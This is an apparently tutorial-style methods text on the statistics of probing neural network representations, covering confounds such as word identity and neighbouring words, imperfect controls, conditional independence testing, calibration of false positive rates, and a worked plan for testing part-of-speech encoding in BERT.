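Suppose a layer encodes only word length. In a balanced sample of nouns and verbs, 55% of long words are nouns and 55% of short words are verbs, so a probe that uses length classifies 55% of words correctly. In a binomial test at the 5% level, its accuracy is significantly above chance in about 24% of samples of 100 words, 93% of samples of 1,000 and practically all samples of 10,000. Each time, it is correct to conclude that the probe performs above chance but false to claim that the layer encodes part of speech.

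### Probing for a concept that is absent

In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) probed networks for a concept that the networks did not need to encode. One experiment used sentence pairs from MultiNLI, the dataset that Ravichander and colleagues also used. The network's task was to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first. The concept was whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "no" or "never". Such words are more common in contradictions.

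The researchers trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, only on pairs without negation words, so negation could not help with the task. They then froze the network and trained a linear probe to detect negation in new sets of pairs. They varied κ across these sets, where κ is the share of pairs that have both a contradiction and a negation word, or neither. A κ of 0.5 means the two labels are unrelated.

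At a κ of 0.5, the probe was right about half the time, as it should be if the concept is absent. Its accuracy rose with κ because it could use what the network had learned about contradiction. At a κ of 0.8, for instance, a probe that detects contradictions perfectly but has no information about negation is right on 80% of pairs. The same pattern appeared in artificial sentences, where the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length.

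Training on a single value of a feature does not guarantee that the feature is absent. Ravichander and colleagues could decode tense from networks that had seen only past-tense sentences. The 50% score at a κ of 0.5 is therefore important evidence, but it shows only that this linear probe could not read negation from the vectors.

Kumar and colleagues also proved that a probe may use a confound it does not need. Their proof concerns linear probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example. Suppose a layer has two activations, and equal numbers of words fall at four points:

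| Word class | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 1 | 1 |
| Noun | 3 | −1 |
| Verb | −1 | −1 |
| Verb | −3 | 1 |

The sign of the first activation identifies every noun and verb, with a margin of 1. The sign of the second matches the word class only half the time. A probe that gives both activations equal weight also classifies every word correctly, and its margin is larger, about 1.41, because the second activation's sign is correct for the words whose first activation is closest to zero. Training therefore favors this probe.

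This result affects a popular test of whether a network uses a feature. Researchers train a probe, remove the direction it found from the activations, repeat this several times, and check whether the network gets worse at its task. When Kumar and colleagues removed "negation" this way from networks that did not use it, accuracy at detecting contradictions fell to 50% for every κ above 0.5, because the probes had found directions related to contradiction. A researcher would have wrongly concluded that the networks relied on negation.

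One remedy is to score the probe on examples in which the concept and the confound disagree, such as contradictions without a negation word. If the probe's accuracy on these examples is A, and a probe trained on data without the correlation reaches A* on them, the paper's spuriousness score is |1 − A/A*|. For example, accuracies of 20% and 80% give a score of 0.75. This check works only for confounds that the researcher has thought of and labelled.

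### Word identity and neighbouring words

For part of speech, the most obvious confound is word identity. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, looked for test items that a probe could solve by memorisation. They report that 89.7% of the test words in the English Web Treebank also occur in the training data with a single tag. (This seems too high for unambiguous words, since words as common as "that" have several tags. It may be the share of test words that occur in the training data at all.)

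Removing memorisable words from the test set lowered the accuracy of a linear probe on BERT's top layer by 15.5%, compared with 59.2% for a copy of BERT with random weights. These words had therefore raised both scores and hidden much of the difference between the networks. The difference after removing them is good evidence that training helped, but it may not come from context, because trained word vectors also place unfamiliar words near familiar ones of the same class.

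A layer can also record which words stand next to each other. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, gave a probe the BERT representation of one word and trained it to name a word up to three places away. The probe had one hidden layer of 64 units, 43,124 training examples and 8,282 possible answers. These were its best results:

| Word to predict | Best accuracy | BERT layer |
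|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 84.8% | 0 |
| Next word | 62.3% | 3 |
| Previous word | 51.2% | 2 |
| Two places away | 24.2% | 6 |
| Three places away | 14.7% | 4 or 5 |

At layer 0, before BERT mixes information between words, accuracy for the neighbours was only 6% to 12%. The researchers consider their figures conservative, because a probe that predicts the wrong neighbour may still have predicted a similar word, which would be almost as useful for grammar.

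A probe could therefore predict part of speech from a record of nearby words. If layer 6 contains the identities of "book" and the word before it, a linear probe can combine these clues, counting "the" towards noun and "to" towards verb. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and propose it as a kind of null hypothesis, which a study should reject before claiming that a network encodes linguistic structure. They suggest that it may also explain why part of speech is easiest to decode from fairly low layers, where the immediate neighbours are also easiest to recover.

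They argue that none of the usual baselines can reject this hypothesis. Fixed word vectors contain no information about neighbouring words. Random networks do mix in that information, but a trained network may simply store it in a form that is easier for a probe to use. This criticism is fair, but the hypothesis becomes impossible to reject if it is extended to the whole sentence, because the data-processing inequality implies that no layer can hold information about a word's class beyond what the complete sentence provides. Researchers therefore have to specify a limited confound, such as the word and its two neighbours, and report what the layer adds to it.

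### Sentences of invented words

Meaning is also a confound for grammar. In "the chef cooked the soup", someone who knows only what the words mean could guess that "chef" and "soup" both belong with "cooked". In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tried to remove such clues by replacing words with invented ones, as Lewis Carroll did in "Jabberwocky". "I enjoyed your presentations very much" became "I povicated your briticists very much". Each invented word had an ending that fit the grammatical role of the word it replaced, so the sentence kept the same grammatical structure.

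The researchers trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences and tested them on both versions. The probes had to recover the sentence's tree, in which lines connect words that depend on each other. The researchers used the large BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models.

The first probe's share of correct connections fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points on the invented words. BERT still led a baseline of fixed word vectors and word positions by 20.4 points. The second probe's score was the correlation between true and predicted distances in the tree. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 reached by connecting every word to the next one.

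Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the networks lack syntax. The probes had learned from normal sentences, where meaning was a useful clue. They might have found more syntax if they had trained on invented words, but there were too few of these to train on. The networks had never seen the invented words, so some of the drop may come from unusual input. BERT's remaining 20-point lead in the first test is fairly strong evidence that its vectors contain some information about sentence structure beyond familiar word meanings.

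### Concept vectors without the concept

Researchers who study image networks often treat the weights of a linear probe as the direction in which the network represents a concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with 148 concepts such as "horse" and "car". For each concept they did the following:

1. Train a probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it.
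2. Run the probe on other images without the concept, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as positive.
3. Train a second probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary images without the concept.
4. Score both probes on 100 new images with the concept and 100 without it.

The first probes averaged 81% accuracy. The second probes averaged 74%, although none of their training images contained the concept, and guessing would have given 50%. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in similar scenes. Images generated to match the "car" direction showed roads and vegetation. The "building" probes often responded to the upper corners of an image, perhaps to detect sky.

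The researchers conclude that a significant part of the first probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The images support this for some concepts, but the 74% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The first probe chose the second probe's training examples, so the two directions would be similar whatever the first probe had learned. If the first probe had found a true "horse" direction, its false positives might be cows and donkeys, which share many features with horses. A probe trained on those would also do well on horses. The experiment does show that a probe can reach 74% accuracy without training on a single example of the concept, so a score of 81% isn't enough to show that a probe has found the concept.

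### Conditional probing

If researchers can measure a confound, they can try to control for it statistically. Conditional probing, which John Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, does this by measuring how much information about the feature a layer adds to a baseline such as fixed word vectors.

Comparing separate scores for the layer and the baseline can miss information that the layer adds. Suppose a probe on fixed word vectors leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about a word's tag, and a probe on layer 12 also leaves 0.30 bits. The layer may have lost some information about the word's identity and gained the same amount about its use in the sentence. If a probe that receives both the word vectors and the layer leaves only 0.10 bits, the layer adds 0.20 bits of usable information. Hewitt and colleagues found that after conditioning on word vectors that ignore context, part of speech was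 accessible in deeper layers than earlier studies had suggested.

The same design could test the context-only hypothesis if the baseline also included the vectors of neighbouring words. However, adding the layer may improve the probe's performance either because the layer adds information about context or because it makes the word's identity easier for the probe to read. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher needs a baseline from which the probe can already read word identity fully.

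### What the encoding probe found

The encoding probe of Shen and colleagues controls for confounds by leaving out one group of features at a time. In terms of unexplained variance (UV), the contribution of a group F is:

contribution of F = UV(all groups except F) − UV(all groups)

The researchers refit the regression each time they leave out a group, choosing again how strongly to penalise large weights. They compute UV on held-out data. If two groups carry the same information, leaving out either one has little effect because the regression can use the other.

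The data came from 100 hours of audiobooks. The main experiments used BERT-base and three versions of wav2vec2, a speech model. One version had only general training on speech, another was further trained to recognize speech, and the third was further trained to identify speakers. The regressions used about 180,000 word pieces for BERT and 230,000 short frames of sound for the speech models, split 80% for training and 20% for testing.

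| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Lexicon | A fixed fastText vector of 100 numbers for each word |
| Syntax | Part of speech, type of grammatical dependency, depth in the sentence's tree, total tree depth, position in the sentence, number of words |
| Speaker | One column for each speaker |
| Phonetics | The probability of each speech sound at that moment |
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness |

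Leaving out the lexicon increased UV more than leaving out syntax, both in BERT and in the two speech models in that comparison. Leaving out syntax still increased UV when the lexicon remained. Both effects were larger in BERT than in the speech models. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode syntactic information beyond what lexical features can explain.

A decoding probe on the general version of wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at its best layer and the speech sound with 70.3% (both averaged over classes). In the encoding probe, however, speaker identity contributed less to the activations than phonetics or acoustics did, and even less in the version trained for speech recognition. In the version trained to identify speakers, the full set of features explained most of the variance in the top four layers. Leaving out the speaker columns raised UV to nearly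 1 there, so these layers contained little besides speaker information.

These results are unlikely to be due to chance. Over ten further random samples, the 95% confidence intervals for the differences in UV were less than 0.002 wide. Shuffling a group of features, which keeps the number of inputs the same, had nearly the same effect as removing the group, so the smaller number of inputs was not the cause.

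The paper also notes that its method finds associations and cannot show what the network uses. Ridge regression may miss nonlinear relationships, and features outside the chosen groups may matter. A group's contribution depends on how many numbers describe it. When the researchers compressed the lexical vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the average contribution in wav2vec2 dropped to 57% of its original size. They therefore advise caution in ranking the groups.

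The syntactic result is also hard to apply to part of speech, because the researchers removed all six syntactic features together. One of the six is the word's position, which BERT's input also includes, so removing the group could increase UV even if the part-of-speech tags contributed nothing.

### When the control is imperfect

Controlling for a confound fully removes its influence only if the researcher has measured it perfectly. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that imperfect measurement can raise error rates to nearly 100%, and that larger samples make the problem worse.

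Suppose an activation H depends only on a property Z, such as the full lexical identity of a word, plus noise:

H = Z + noise

Both Z and the noise have a variance of 1. A feature Y, such as part of speech coded as a number with a variance of 1, has a correlation of 0.7 with Z but no effect of its own on H. The researcher can't observe Z and controls for a measurement of it instead:

C = Z + measurement error

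If the error has a variance of 0.25, the reliability of C (the share of its variance that comes from Z) is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The coefficient of Y in a regression of H on Y and C is then

b = [Cov(H, Y) Var(C) − Cov(H, C) Cov(Y, C)] / [Var(Y) Var(C) − Cov(Y, C)²]

= (0.7 × 1.25 − 1 × 0.7) / (1.25 − 0.49) ≈ 0.23

For any correlation ρ and reliability r, this simplifies to

b = ρ(1 − r) / (1 − rρ²)

which here is 0.7 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.49), again 0.23. Without any control, the coefficient would be 0.7, so the control removes about two thirds of the false effect. The rest remains because Y and C are both imperfect measures of Z. Each contains information about Z that the other lacks, so the regression uses both.

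The table shows how often a two-sided test at the 5% level finds Y significant when ρ is 0.7:

| Reliability of the control | 100 observations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 38% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.90 | 15% | 81% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 32% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 6% | 16% | 87% |
| 1.00 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A reliability of 0.95 would be excellent for a psychological questionnaire, but it offers almost no protection with 10,000 independent observations. The regression tests the hypothesis that Y adds nothing to C. That hypothesis is false, so rejecting it is not a Type I error. The error is to conclude that Y adds something to Z.

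A researcher who finds a coefficient b can work out how unreliable the control would have to be to produce it. Solving the formula for r gives

r = (ρ − b) / (ρ − bρ²)

With ρ = 0.7 and a coefficient of 0.05, r is about 0.96. If the control's reliability could plausibly be that low, the coefficient is weak evidence of an independent effect. This calculation assumes the activation depends on Z as in the example. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly but also need good information about reliability.

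### Are fixed word vectors a good enough control?

Shen and colleagues describe their fastText vectors as a proxy for lexical information. The derivation above and other results in their paper suggest that this proxy may be too imperfect to support their conclusion about syntax, though they did not test this possibility.

A linear probe on their 100-dimensional fastText vectors predicted part of speech with only 62.8% accuracy. Liu and colleagues' probe reached 90.49% with GloVe, although the two studies used different data and tags. The fastText vectors therefore probably leave out much of what a word's identity reveals about its tag, at least in a form linear regression can use. The lexicon's contribution to wav2vec2 also kept growing as the vectors grew from 10 dimensions to 100, so even 100 may not capture everything. If a layer of BERT held only word identities, adding part-of-speech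 columns could still improve the regression by supplying some of the missing lexical information.

BERT's layer 0 vectors depend only on the word piece and its position, so they can't reflect how a sentence uses a word. Shen and colleagues report that leaving out syntax always increased UV, and their plots include layer 0. If "always" includes layer 0, the increase there must come from position or from lexical information that fastText missed. These could then also explain some of the increase in later layers.

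The narrow confidence intervals do not help with this problem. In the worked example, leaving out Y increases UV from 0.584 to 0.600. That false contribution of 0.016 is eight times the width of the intervals and would appear in every large sample.

Word identity is a better control for this purpose. The researcher subtracts each word's average activation from the activation at each of its occurrences, then tests whether the remainder differs between, for example, noun and verb uses of "book". Word identity is known exactly, so its reliability is 1. Words with only one tag no longer contribute, so the conclusion covers only ambiguous words. Meaning remains a confound, since the noun "book" and the verb "book" refer to different things.

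The result for speakers is much less likely to be a false positive. The acoustic and phonetic features together identified the speaker only 7.1% of the time, so they overlap little with the speaker columns. When the correlation ρ is close to zero, so is the false coefficient. An imperfect control also could not explain why speaker identity accounts for nearly all the explained variance in the top layers of one model. However, the speaker columns also capture anything else that stays constant for a speaker, such as the microphone.

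### Why no test works in every case

Even when a confound C is measured perfectly, it is hard to test whether a representation R and a feature Y are independent given C. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2020) that, without further assumptions, no test can both limit false positives and detect real dependence better than chance.

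Their theorem concerns variables with continuous distributions. For any sample size and significance level α, if a test rejects with probability at most α for every distribution in which R and Y are independent given C, then the same bound holds for every distribution in which they are dependent given C. At the 5% level, such a test has at most 5% power against any alternative, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in twenty.

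To see why, suppose that R and Y are dependent given C, and that someone changes C slightly by hiding a copy of Y in its distant decimal places. The exact value of C now determines Y, so R can't add any information about Y and the null hypothesis is true. But a finite sample looks almost the same as before, because no method will find the hidden copy unless it was designed for that particular code. A test that usually rejects the null hypothesis before the change will also usually reject it afterwards, when rejecting it is a Type I error.

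Real confounds seldom hide information in this way, and researchers can regain power by assuming that they do not. Shah and Peters proposed a test that works if R and Y depend on C in a form that a regression can learn well:

1. Predict R from C, and compute the residuals.
2. Predict Y from C, and compute the residuals.
3. Multiply the two residuals for each of the n observations.
4. Divide the average product by its standard error, and compare the result with a normal distribution.

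Under the null hypothesis, the residuals are uncorrelated if both regressions are accurate. If both are inaccurate, both sets of residuals still depend partly on C, so they can correlate with each other. The test is valid in large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. With 10,000 observations and residuals that have a variance of 1, the standard error is about 0.01. If each regression misses the true relationship by a mean squared error of 0.02, these errors can shift the average product of the residuals by up to 0.02, or two standard errors. The test also can detect only dependence that leaves the residuals correlated on average.

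CUTTIE, the procedure for testing groups of neurons, also requires the confound to be measured well, because even accurate regressions cannot make up for a poorly measured one.

The theorem does not apply to a confound whose values each occur many times, such as word identity. The within-word shuffle described earlier therefore remains valid if each word's occurrences are exchangeable. Shuffling is harder when the confound also includes neighbouring words, because most combinations of a word and its two neighbours occur only once in a corpus, so there is nothing to shuffle. The researcher then has to decide which contexts are similar enough to treat as equivalent, and the test's reliability depends on that judgement.

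## How can a probing procedure's false positive rate be measured?

The false positive rate of a probing study depends on every step between recording the activations and reporting a p-value, and often no formula covers the whole sequence. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, for example, the researchers fitted each probe many times, fitted null probes the same way on shuffled labels, and compared the two sets of accuracies with a t-test. They then applied Holm's procedure and required the 5% margin described earlier. The t-test counts each fit as an observation, so more fits lower the p-value without adding evaluation sentences, while the margin makes false positives rarer. The net effect is hard to calculate, but a researcher can measure it by running the whole procedure on data with nothing to find, a check called calibration.

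### Calibration step by step

1. State the null hypothesis and build a dataset in which it is true.
2. Run the whole procedure on this dataset, including tuning the probe, choosing the layer and computing the p-value.
3. Record whether the procedure rejects the null hypothesis at the chosen level.
4. Repeat with R new datasets. The share of rejections is an estimate of the Type I error rate.

If the true rate is p, the standard error of the estimate is

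√(p(1 − p) / R)

With 1,000 runs and a true false positive rate of 5%, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.7 percentage points, so a valid test will usually reject in 3.6% to 6.4% of runs. With 200 runs, as in CUTTIE's simulations, the standard error is 1.5 points. With 50 runs it is 3.1 points, which is too imprecise for most purposes. A procedure with a true rate of 10% would reject in three or fewer of 50 runs about a quarter of the time, and so appear sound.

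A researcher can easily get the second step wrong, for example by finding that layer 6 gives the best score on the real data and then using layer 6 in every calibration run. Those runs leave out the search over layers, so the measured error rate may be 5% when the procedure's true rate is 28%, the figure given earlier for 13 layers with a correlation of 0.5.

How to build the data depends on the null hypothesis. For independence, the researcher can label words by coin flips. For the random-network hypothesis, the researcher can replace the trained network with another untrained one. If the confound is word identity, the researcher can shuffle tags among the uses of each word. Unmodified real data are rarely suitable because the null hypothesis is unlikely to be exactly true of them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) makes this point about comparisons between two systems,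 which are likely to differ at least slightly. The same paper tests whether one system is better than another, and it calibrates the test for the case where they are equally good because the false positive rate is highest there.

Calibration can also reveal that a researcher has set the chance level wrong. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model's activations reveal which of two unchosen options in a small artificial world could have continued. The worlds came in pairs, with option B correct in one and option C in the other. Sion first planned to count the pairs in which the probe was right both times, and took chance to be 25%. But a probe that gives opposite answers in the two worlds, with no information about which is which, is right both times in half the pairs and wrong both times in the other half. After running simulations with no information to find, and before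 recording the activations for that experiment, Sion dropped the 25% threshold and instead compared accuracy on single worlds with 50%. The probe then scored 52.1% (p = 0.18).

### A probe for leaked test questions

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used calibration to design a whole procedure for detecting benchmark contamination. Contamination occurs when the questions used to test a language model were also in its training text, so a high test score may reflect memory instead of ability.

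Braun's procedure compares suspect items from the benchmark with reference items that were not in the model's training data. At each layer, it trains a linear probe on the model's activations to distinguish the two sets. If training on an item leaves a trace, the probe might detect it. But the sets may also differ in topic, length or vocabulary, and a probe can use those differences too. The null hypothesis is therefore that the activations separate the sets no better than the textual differences alone would allow.

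For calibration, Braun generated artificial activations for 12 layers of 96 numbers each, with 200 suspect and 400 reference items. In one simulator, the layers were independent and Gaussian. In the other, each layer added to the one before it, as in a transformer, and extreme values were more common. The two sets differed in a surface property but had no trace of memory, so every rejection at the 5% level was a Type I error. Braun tried a simple design first in each of four respects and replaced it when it failed:

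| First design | Highest error rate | Replacement | Error rate after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the accuracy of a control probe that reads only surface features | 98.8% | Compare layers with each other | 0–2.5% |
| Assume that text differences are equally easy to read at every layer | 71.7% | Measure them at every layer with a placebo comparison | 5.0% |
| Resample the items but keep the fitted probe | 8.7% | Shuffle the labels and refit the probe | 2.0–2.5% |
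| Use half as many items for the placebo comparison | 21.7% | Use equal numbers of items | 6.7% |

The first design took the highest accuracy of the probes on the activations and subtracted the accuracy of a control probe on surface features alone. The control probe's accuracy fell from 65.2% with 96 inputs to 60.9% with 400 and 57.0% with 1,200, because a probe with more inputs and the same number of examples has more difficulty finding the useful direction. The weaker control was easier to beat, so the false positive rate rose from 3.0% to 53.0% and then 98.8%, although the simulated model had not changed.

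Braun's replacement gives each layer a weight w, with the weights adding up to zero, and tests the weighted sum of the accuracies A. Subtracting the same control accuracy c from every layer then makes no difference:

Σ w(A − c) = Σ wA − c Σ w = Σ wA

If the first, middle and last layers have weights of −1, 0 and 1 and accuracies of 60%, 63% and 66%, the result is 6 points for any value of c. However, the test can detect only a signal that changes with depth, because a trace of memory that raised accuracy equally at every layer would cancel out along with the control.

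This contrast between layers raises another difficulty, because surface differences can also become easier or harder to read with depth. When Braun made these differences grow from the first layer to the last, the error rate was 28.3% with 25% growth and 71.7% with 50% growth. In the transformer-like simulator, accuracy under the null hypothesis instead fell from 75.4% to 65.7%. The test then never rejected the null hypothesis and lost all power to detect a real signal.

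The remedy is a placebo comparison. Braun splits the reference items, none of which the model has seen, into two groups that differ in some surface feature. A search looks for the split that makes the groups about as easy to tell apart at layer 0 as the suspect and reference sets. The researcher trains the same probes on these two groups and subtracts their accuracies:

T = Σ w(A_real − A_placebo)

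The placebo groups need to be as large as the sets in the real comparison, because a probe's accuracy depends on how many examples it learns from. With half as many items, the error rate in one simulator rose from 6.7% to 21.7%. The other simulator showed no such difference.

The third failure concerns the p-value. Braun first resampled items while keeping the fitted probe, which measures how much the score depends on the test items but not on the training items. Refitting the probe on shuffled labels measures both. The reasoning is sound, but the simulated evidence for it is weak. An error rate of 8.7% is roughly 7 rejections in 80 runs, and a valid 5% test would reject at least that often in about one in ten sets of 80 runs.

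The number of runs also limits the precision of the other results. Braun states that each setting had 40 to 60 runs, but some must have had more, because a rate of 3.0% is impossible with so few. The failures at 72% and 99% are far too large to be due to chance. It is less certain that the final version's error rate is exactly 5%. Its rates averaged 6.4%, and ranged from 3.3% to 8.3%, in the six settings that varied how surface differences changed with depth. If each setting had 60 independent runs, the 95% interval for that average is about 4% to 9%.

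### Why the repaired procedure failed on real models

Braun then applied the procedure to Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. One comparison used WikiMIA, a dataset whose seen and unseen texts come from different periods. A classifier that never used the language model distinguished them 86% of the time, so the procedure returned no verdict. The other comparisons used training and validation text from the Pile, the collection on which Pythia was trained. These sets looked alike as text, and all four tests were far from significant.

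The procedure may be poorly calibrated, although Braun took these four results as a sign that it behaves well. When the null hypothesis is true, the p-values of a well-calibrated test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but these were all 0.94 or higher. The two models were tested on the same texts, so there are perhaps only two independent results, and the chance that both would be so high is about 0.4%. One possible explanation is that the placebo comparison subtracted too much, which would reduce the procedure's power.

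A stricter check was possible with a model of 1.4 billion parameters that Yonatan Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated. They had added a random selection of questions from PIQA, a test of physical common sense, to its training text. The seen and unseen questions therefore differed as text only by chance. Braun tested two versions of the model, which had seen each question 7 or 50 times:

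| Times seen | Text given to the model | p-value | Spread of the placebo term relative to the null distribution | p-value with this spread included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

One result was significant and would have remained so after a Bonferroni correction for four tests. But it came from the model that had been exposed to the questions fewer times, the result for the question alone was in the opposite direction, and the effect was not significant without the placebo term. Because of these inconsistencies, Braun examined the placebo term.

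The permutation test had treated the placebo correction as a fixed number, although it depends on a random split of the reference items. When Braun recalculated the correction with eight random seeds per test, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. The fix was to add random noise of the same size as this variation to every shuffled score, which widens the null distribution.

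A rough calculation explains the large change in the p-value. If the null distribution is approximately normal, a one-sided p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a score 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. Adding independent variation with a standard deviation 1.31 times as large multiplies the total standard deviation by √(1 + 1.31²), or about 1.65. The same score is then only 1.47 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a p-value of about 0.07, close to Braun's 0.0745. By the same reasoning, the unwidened test had a true false positive rate of roughly 16% to 19% on these data, rather than the nominal 5%.

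The new p-value is uncertain. A standard deviation estimated from eight values is typically off by about a quarter, which could put the p-value anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.11. The placebo and real comparisons also share reference items, so their errors are probably not independent. Braun treats a result this close to the threshold as unresolved.

The simulations did not reveal the problem because their placebo split was too easy. Braun split the simulated items by a variable closely related to the property that made them differ, so every split gave nearly the same result. Nobody knows that property for real text, and a split by some substitute can be almost arbitrary. When Braun used a worse substitute in a later simulation, the standard deviation of the placebo term grew about twentyfold. Braun had tested for this weakness in an earlier simulation in the same paper, but the results suggested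 that a poor substitute only reduces power and leaves the error rate at or below 5%.

Braun also recommends a check that might have exposed the problem on real text. The researcher randomly splits the reference items, labels one half "suspect" and runs the whole procedure. Braun suggests 20 repetitions, which is too few. A test with a false positive rate of 16% would reject about three times in 20, but a valid test would also reject three or more times in 8% of such checks. A few hundred repetitions would be far more informative, though not fully independent because they reuse the same items.

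*Excess Separability* is a single-author preprint from August 2026. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October, and its Hugging Face page lists no models or datasets that cite it. The code is public, and the simulations take about ten minutes on four processor cores, so the error rates in the first table should be easy to check.

### What a simulation can certify

A simulation is better at showing that a procedure is invalid than that it is valid. If a test has an error rate of 72% on simple artificial data, a researcher needs a specific reason to believe it would do better on a language model. If the error rate is 5%, that figure applies only to data that resemble the simulation in the respects that matter, and Braun's placebo split shows how hard those respects are to identify.

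A false positive rate averaged over several simulations depends on which settings were simulated. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026), which examines tests adapted from brain research to language models, reports 989 false decisions in 12,000 simulated datasets, or about 8%. The researchers decline to call this a general false positive rate, because they chose the twelve settings themselves and other settings would have given a different average.

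Artificial activations are arguably too simple. Real activations are correlated across layers, some of their 768 numbers vary far more than others, and their relation to the text is complicated. One solution is to keep the real activations and make only the labels artificial. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*. Earlier work had found that routing signals, which record how a network directs information internally, help a probe predict whether the network's answer is correct. Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether such an improvement means that the signals hold information that the network's outputs, such as its confidence, don't contain.

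One study fitted a formula that predicts correctness from confidence alone, and used it to draw new labels of "correct" and "incorrect" for real images. The routing signals therefore could not contain any information about the new labels beyond what confidence provided. Adding them nevertheless appeared to improve the predictions of a probe with one hidden layer in 308 of 600 evaluations, but never those of a linear probe.

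The cause was the software's early-stopping option, which the researchers had switched on. It kept the version of each probe with the best accuracy on validation data, but the researchers compared probes by log loss, which also depends on how confident each prediction is. The probe that used confidence alone reached its best accuracy after 18 passes through the data on average, when its log loss was still poor, and would have reached its best log loss after 56. Much of the apparent benefit of routing signals came from this undertrained baseline. When the researchers selected both probes by log loss from the same training runs, the number of false improvements fell from 50 to 0 in 120 evaluations.

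The error also appeared in 80 of 120 evaluations when Gaussian noise replaced the routing signals, so very simple artificial inputs would have been enough to discover it. Realistic activations matter more for problems like Braun's, where the outcome depends on how the text varies.

Calibration should also include runs with a planted signal, to measure power, because a test that detects nothing can have a low false positive rate. After the correction, Liang and colleagues planted a weak signal of about 0.005 nats (0.007 bits) per image in the data. The corrected comparison missed it in all 20 datasets in each of two settings. A conditional permutation test found it in 11 of the 20 datasets in one setting and 10 in the other. This test shuffles the routing signals among images but is more likely to choose arrangements that are plausible given the network's outputs, so the shuffled data keep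 the relation between routing signals and outputs. It produced only 59 false positives in 3,840 evaluations with no signal to find.

Simulations that use real activations are still partly artificial. Liang and colleagues' labels depended on confidence through one simple formula, and they note that their results do not show that the conditional test is valid for other relationships. Nor can any simulation show that a researcher chose the right null hypothesis. For example, a perfectly calibrated test against chance will still reject the null hypothesis for a layer that encodes only word endings.

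Researchers can use the results to adjust a test as well as check it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how much probe scores vary under an exact null hypothesis and adopted a standard deviation 1.4 times the one calculated for independent observations. This removed 14 of 176 apparent detections, all for weak signals. If the true standard deviation is 1.4 times the assumed one, a one-sided test at the 5% level has a false positive rate of about 12%.

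### A plan for part of speech in BERT

The following plan applies these lessons to the running example. The numbers are suggestions, and the researcher should choose final values before looking at any results.

1. Claim. The BERT-base network that Google released has a layer that shows whether an English word is used as a noun or a verb, beyond what the word and its two neighbours reveal. The layers above the word vectors learned this in training.
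2. Null hypotheses. Among uses of the same word, the layer is unrelated to the tag. The layer adds nothing to the word and its two neighbours. The trained layers do no better than random ones.
3. Unit of sampling. The unit is the word type. The researcher collects 300 words with both uses, such as "book" and "visit", and takes five noun uses and five verb uses of each, all from different documents. Knowing the word is then no help in guessing the tag.
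4. Split. The probe trains on 150 words, the researcher chooses the layer and the probe's settings on another 50, and the last 100 are for one final test. No document contributes to more than one part.
5. Statistic. For each test word, the researcher computes the share of its ten uses that a linear probe tags correctly, and then averages over the 100 words.
6. Permutations. The researcher shuffles the tags among each test word's ten uses 9,999 times and rescores the probe's fixed predictions. The p-value formula includes the added 1.
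7. Confounds. On separate documents, the researcher fits a model that predicts the tag from the word and its neighbours. There are 252 ways to assign five noun tags and five verb tags to ten uses. The shuffles in step 6 treat them as equally likely. A second set of 9,999 shuffles draws each arrangement with a probability proportional to the product of the model's probabilities for its tags, so a probe that only uses the neighbours should do about as well on the redrawn tags as on the real ones.
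8. Random networks. The researcher creates 99 copies of BERT with the trained word vectors and random weights elsewhere, and repeats the choice of layer and the training of the probe for each. The trained network has to rank among the top five of the 100 and beat the random average by at least 2 percentage points. Resampling the test words and random networks gives an interval for this gap.
9. Correction. Only one layer reaches the final test, so the 12 layers need no correction. The three hypotheses need none either, because the claim requires rejecting all of them. If the claim is false because one of them is true, the researcher can make the claim only by wrongly rejecting that one, which has a probability of at most 5% if its test is valid.

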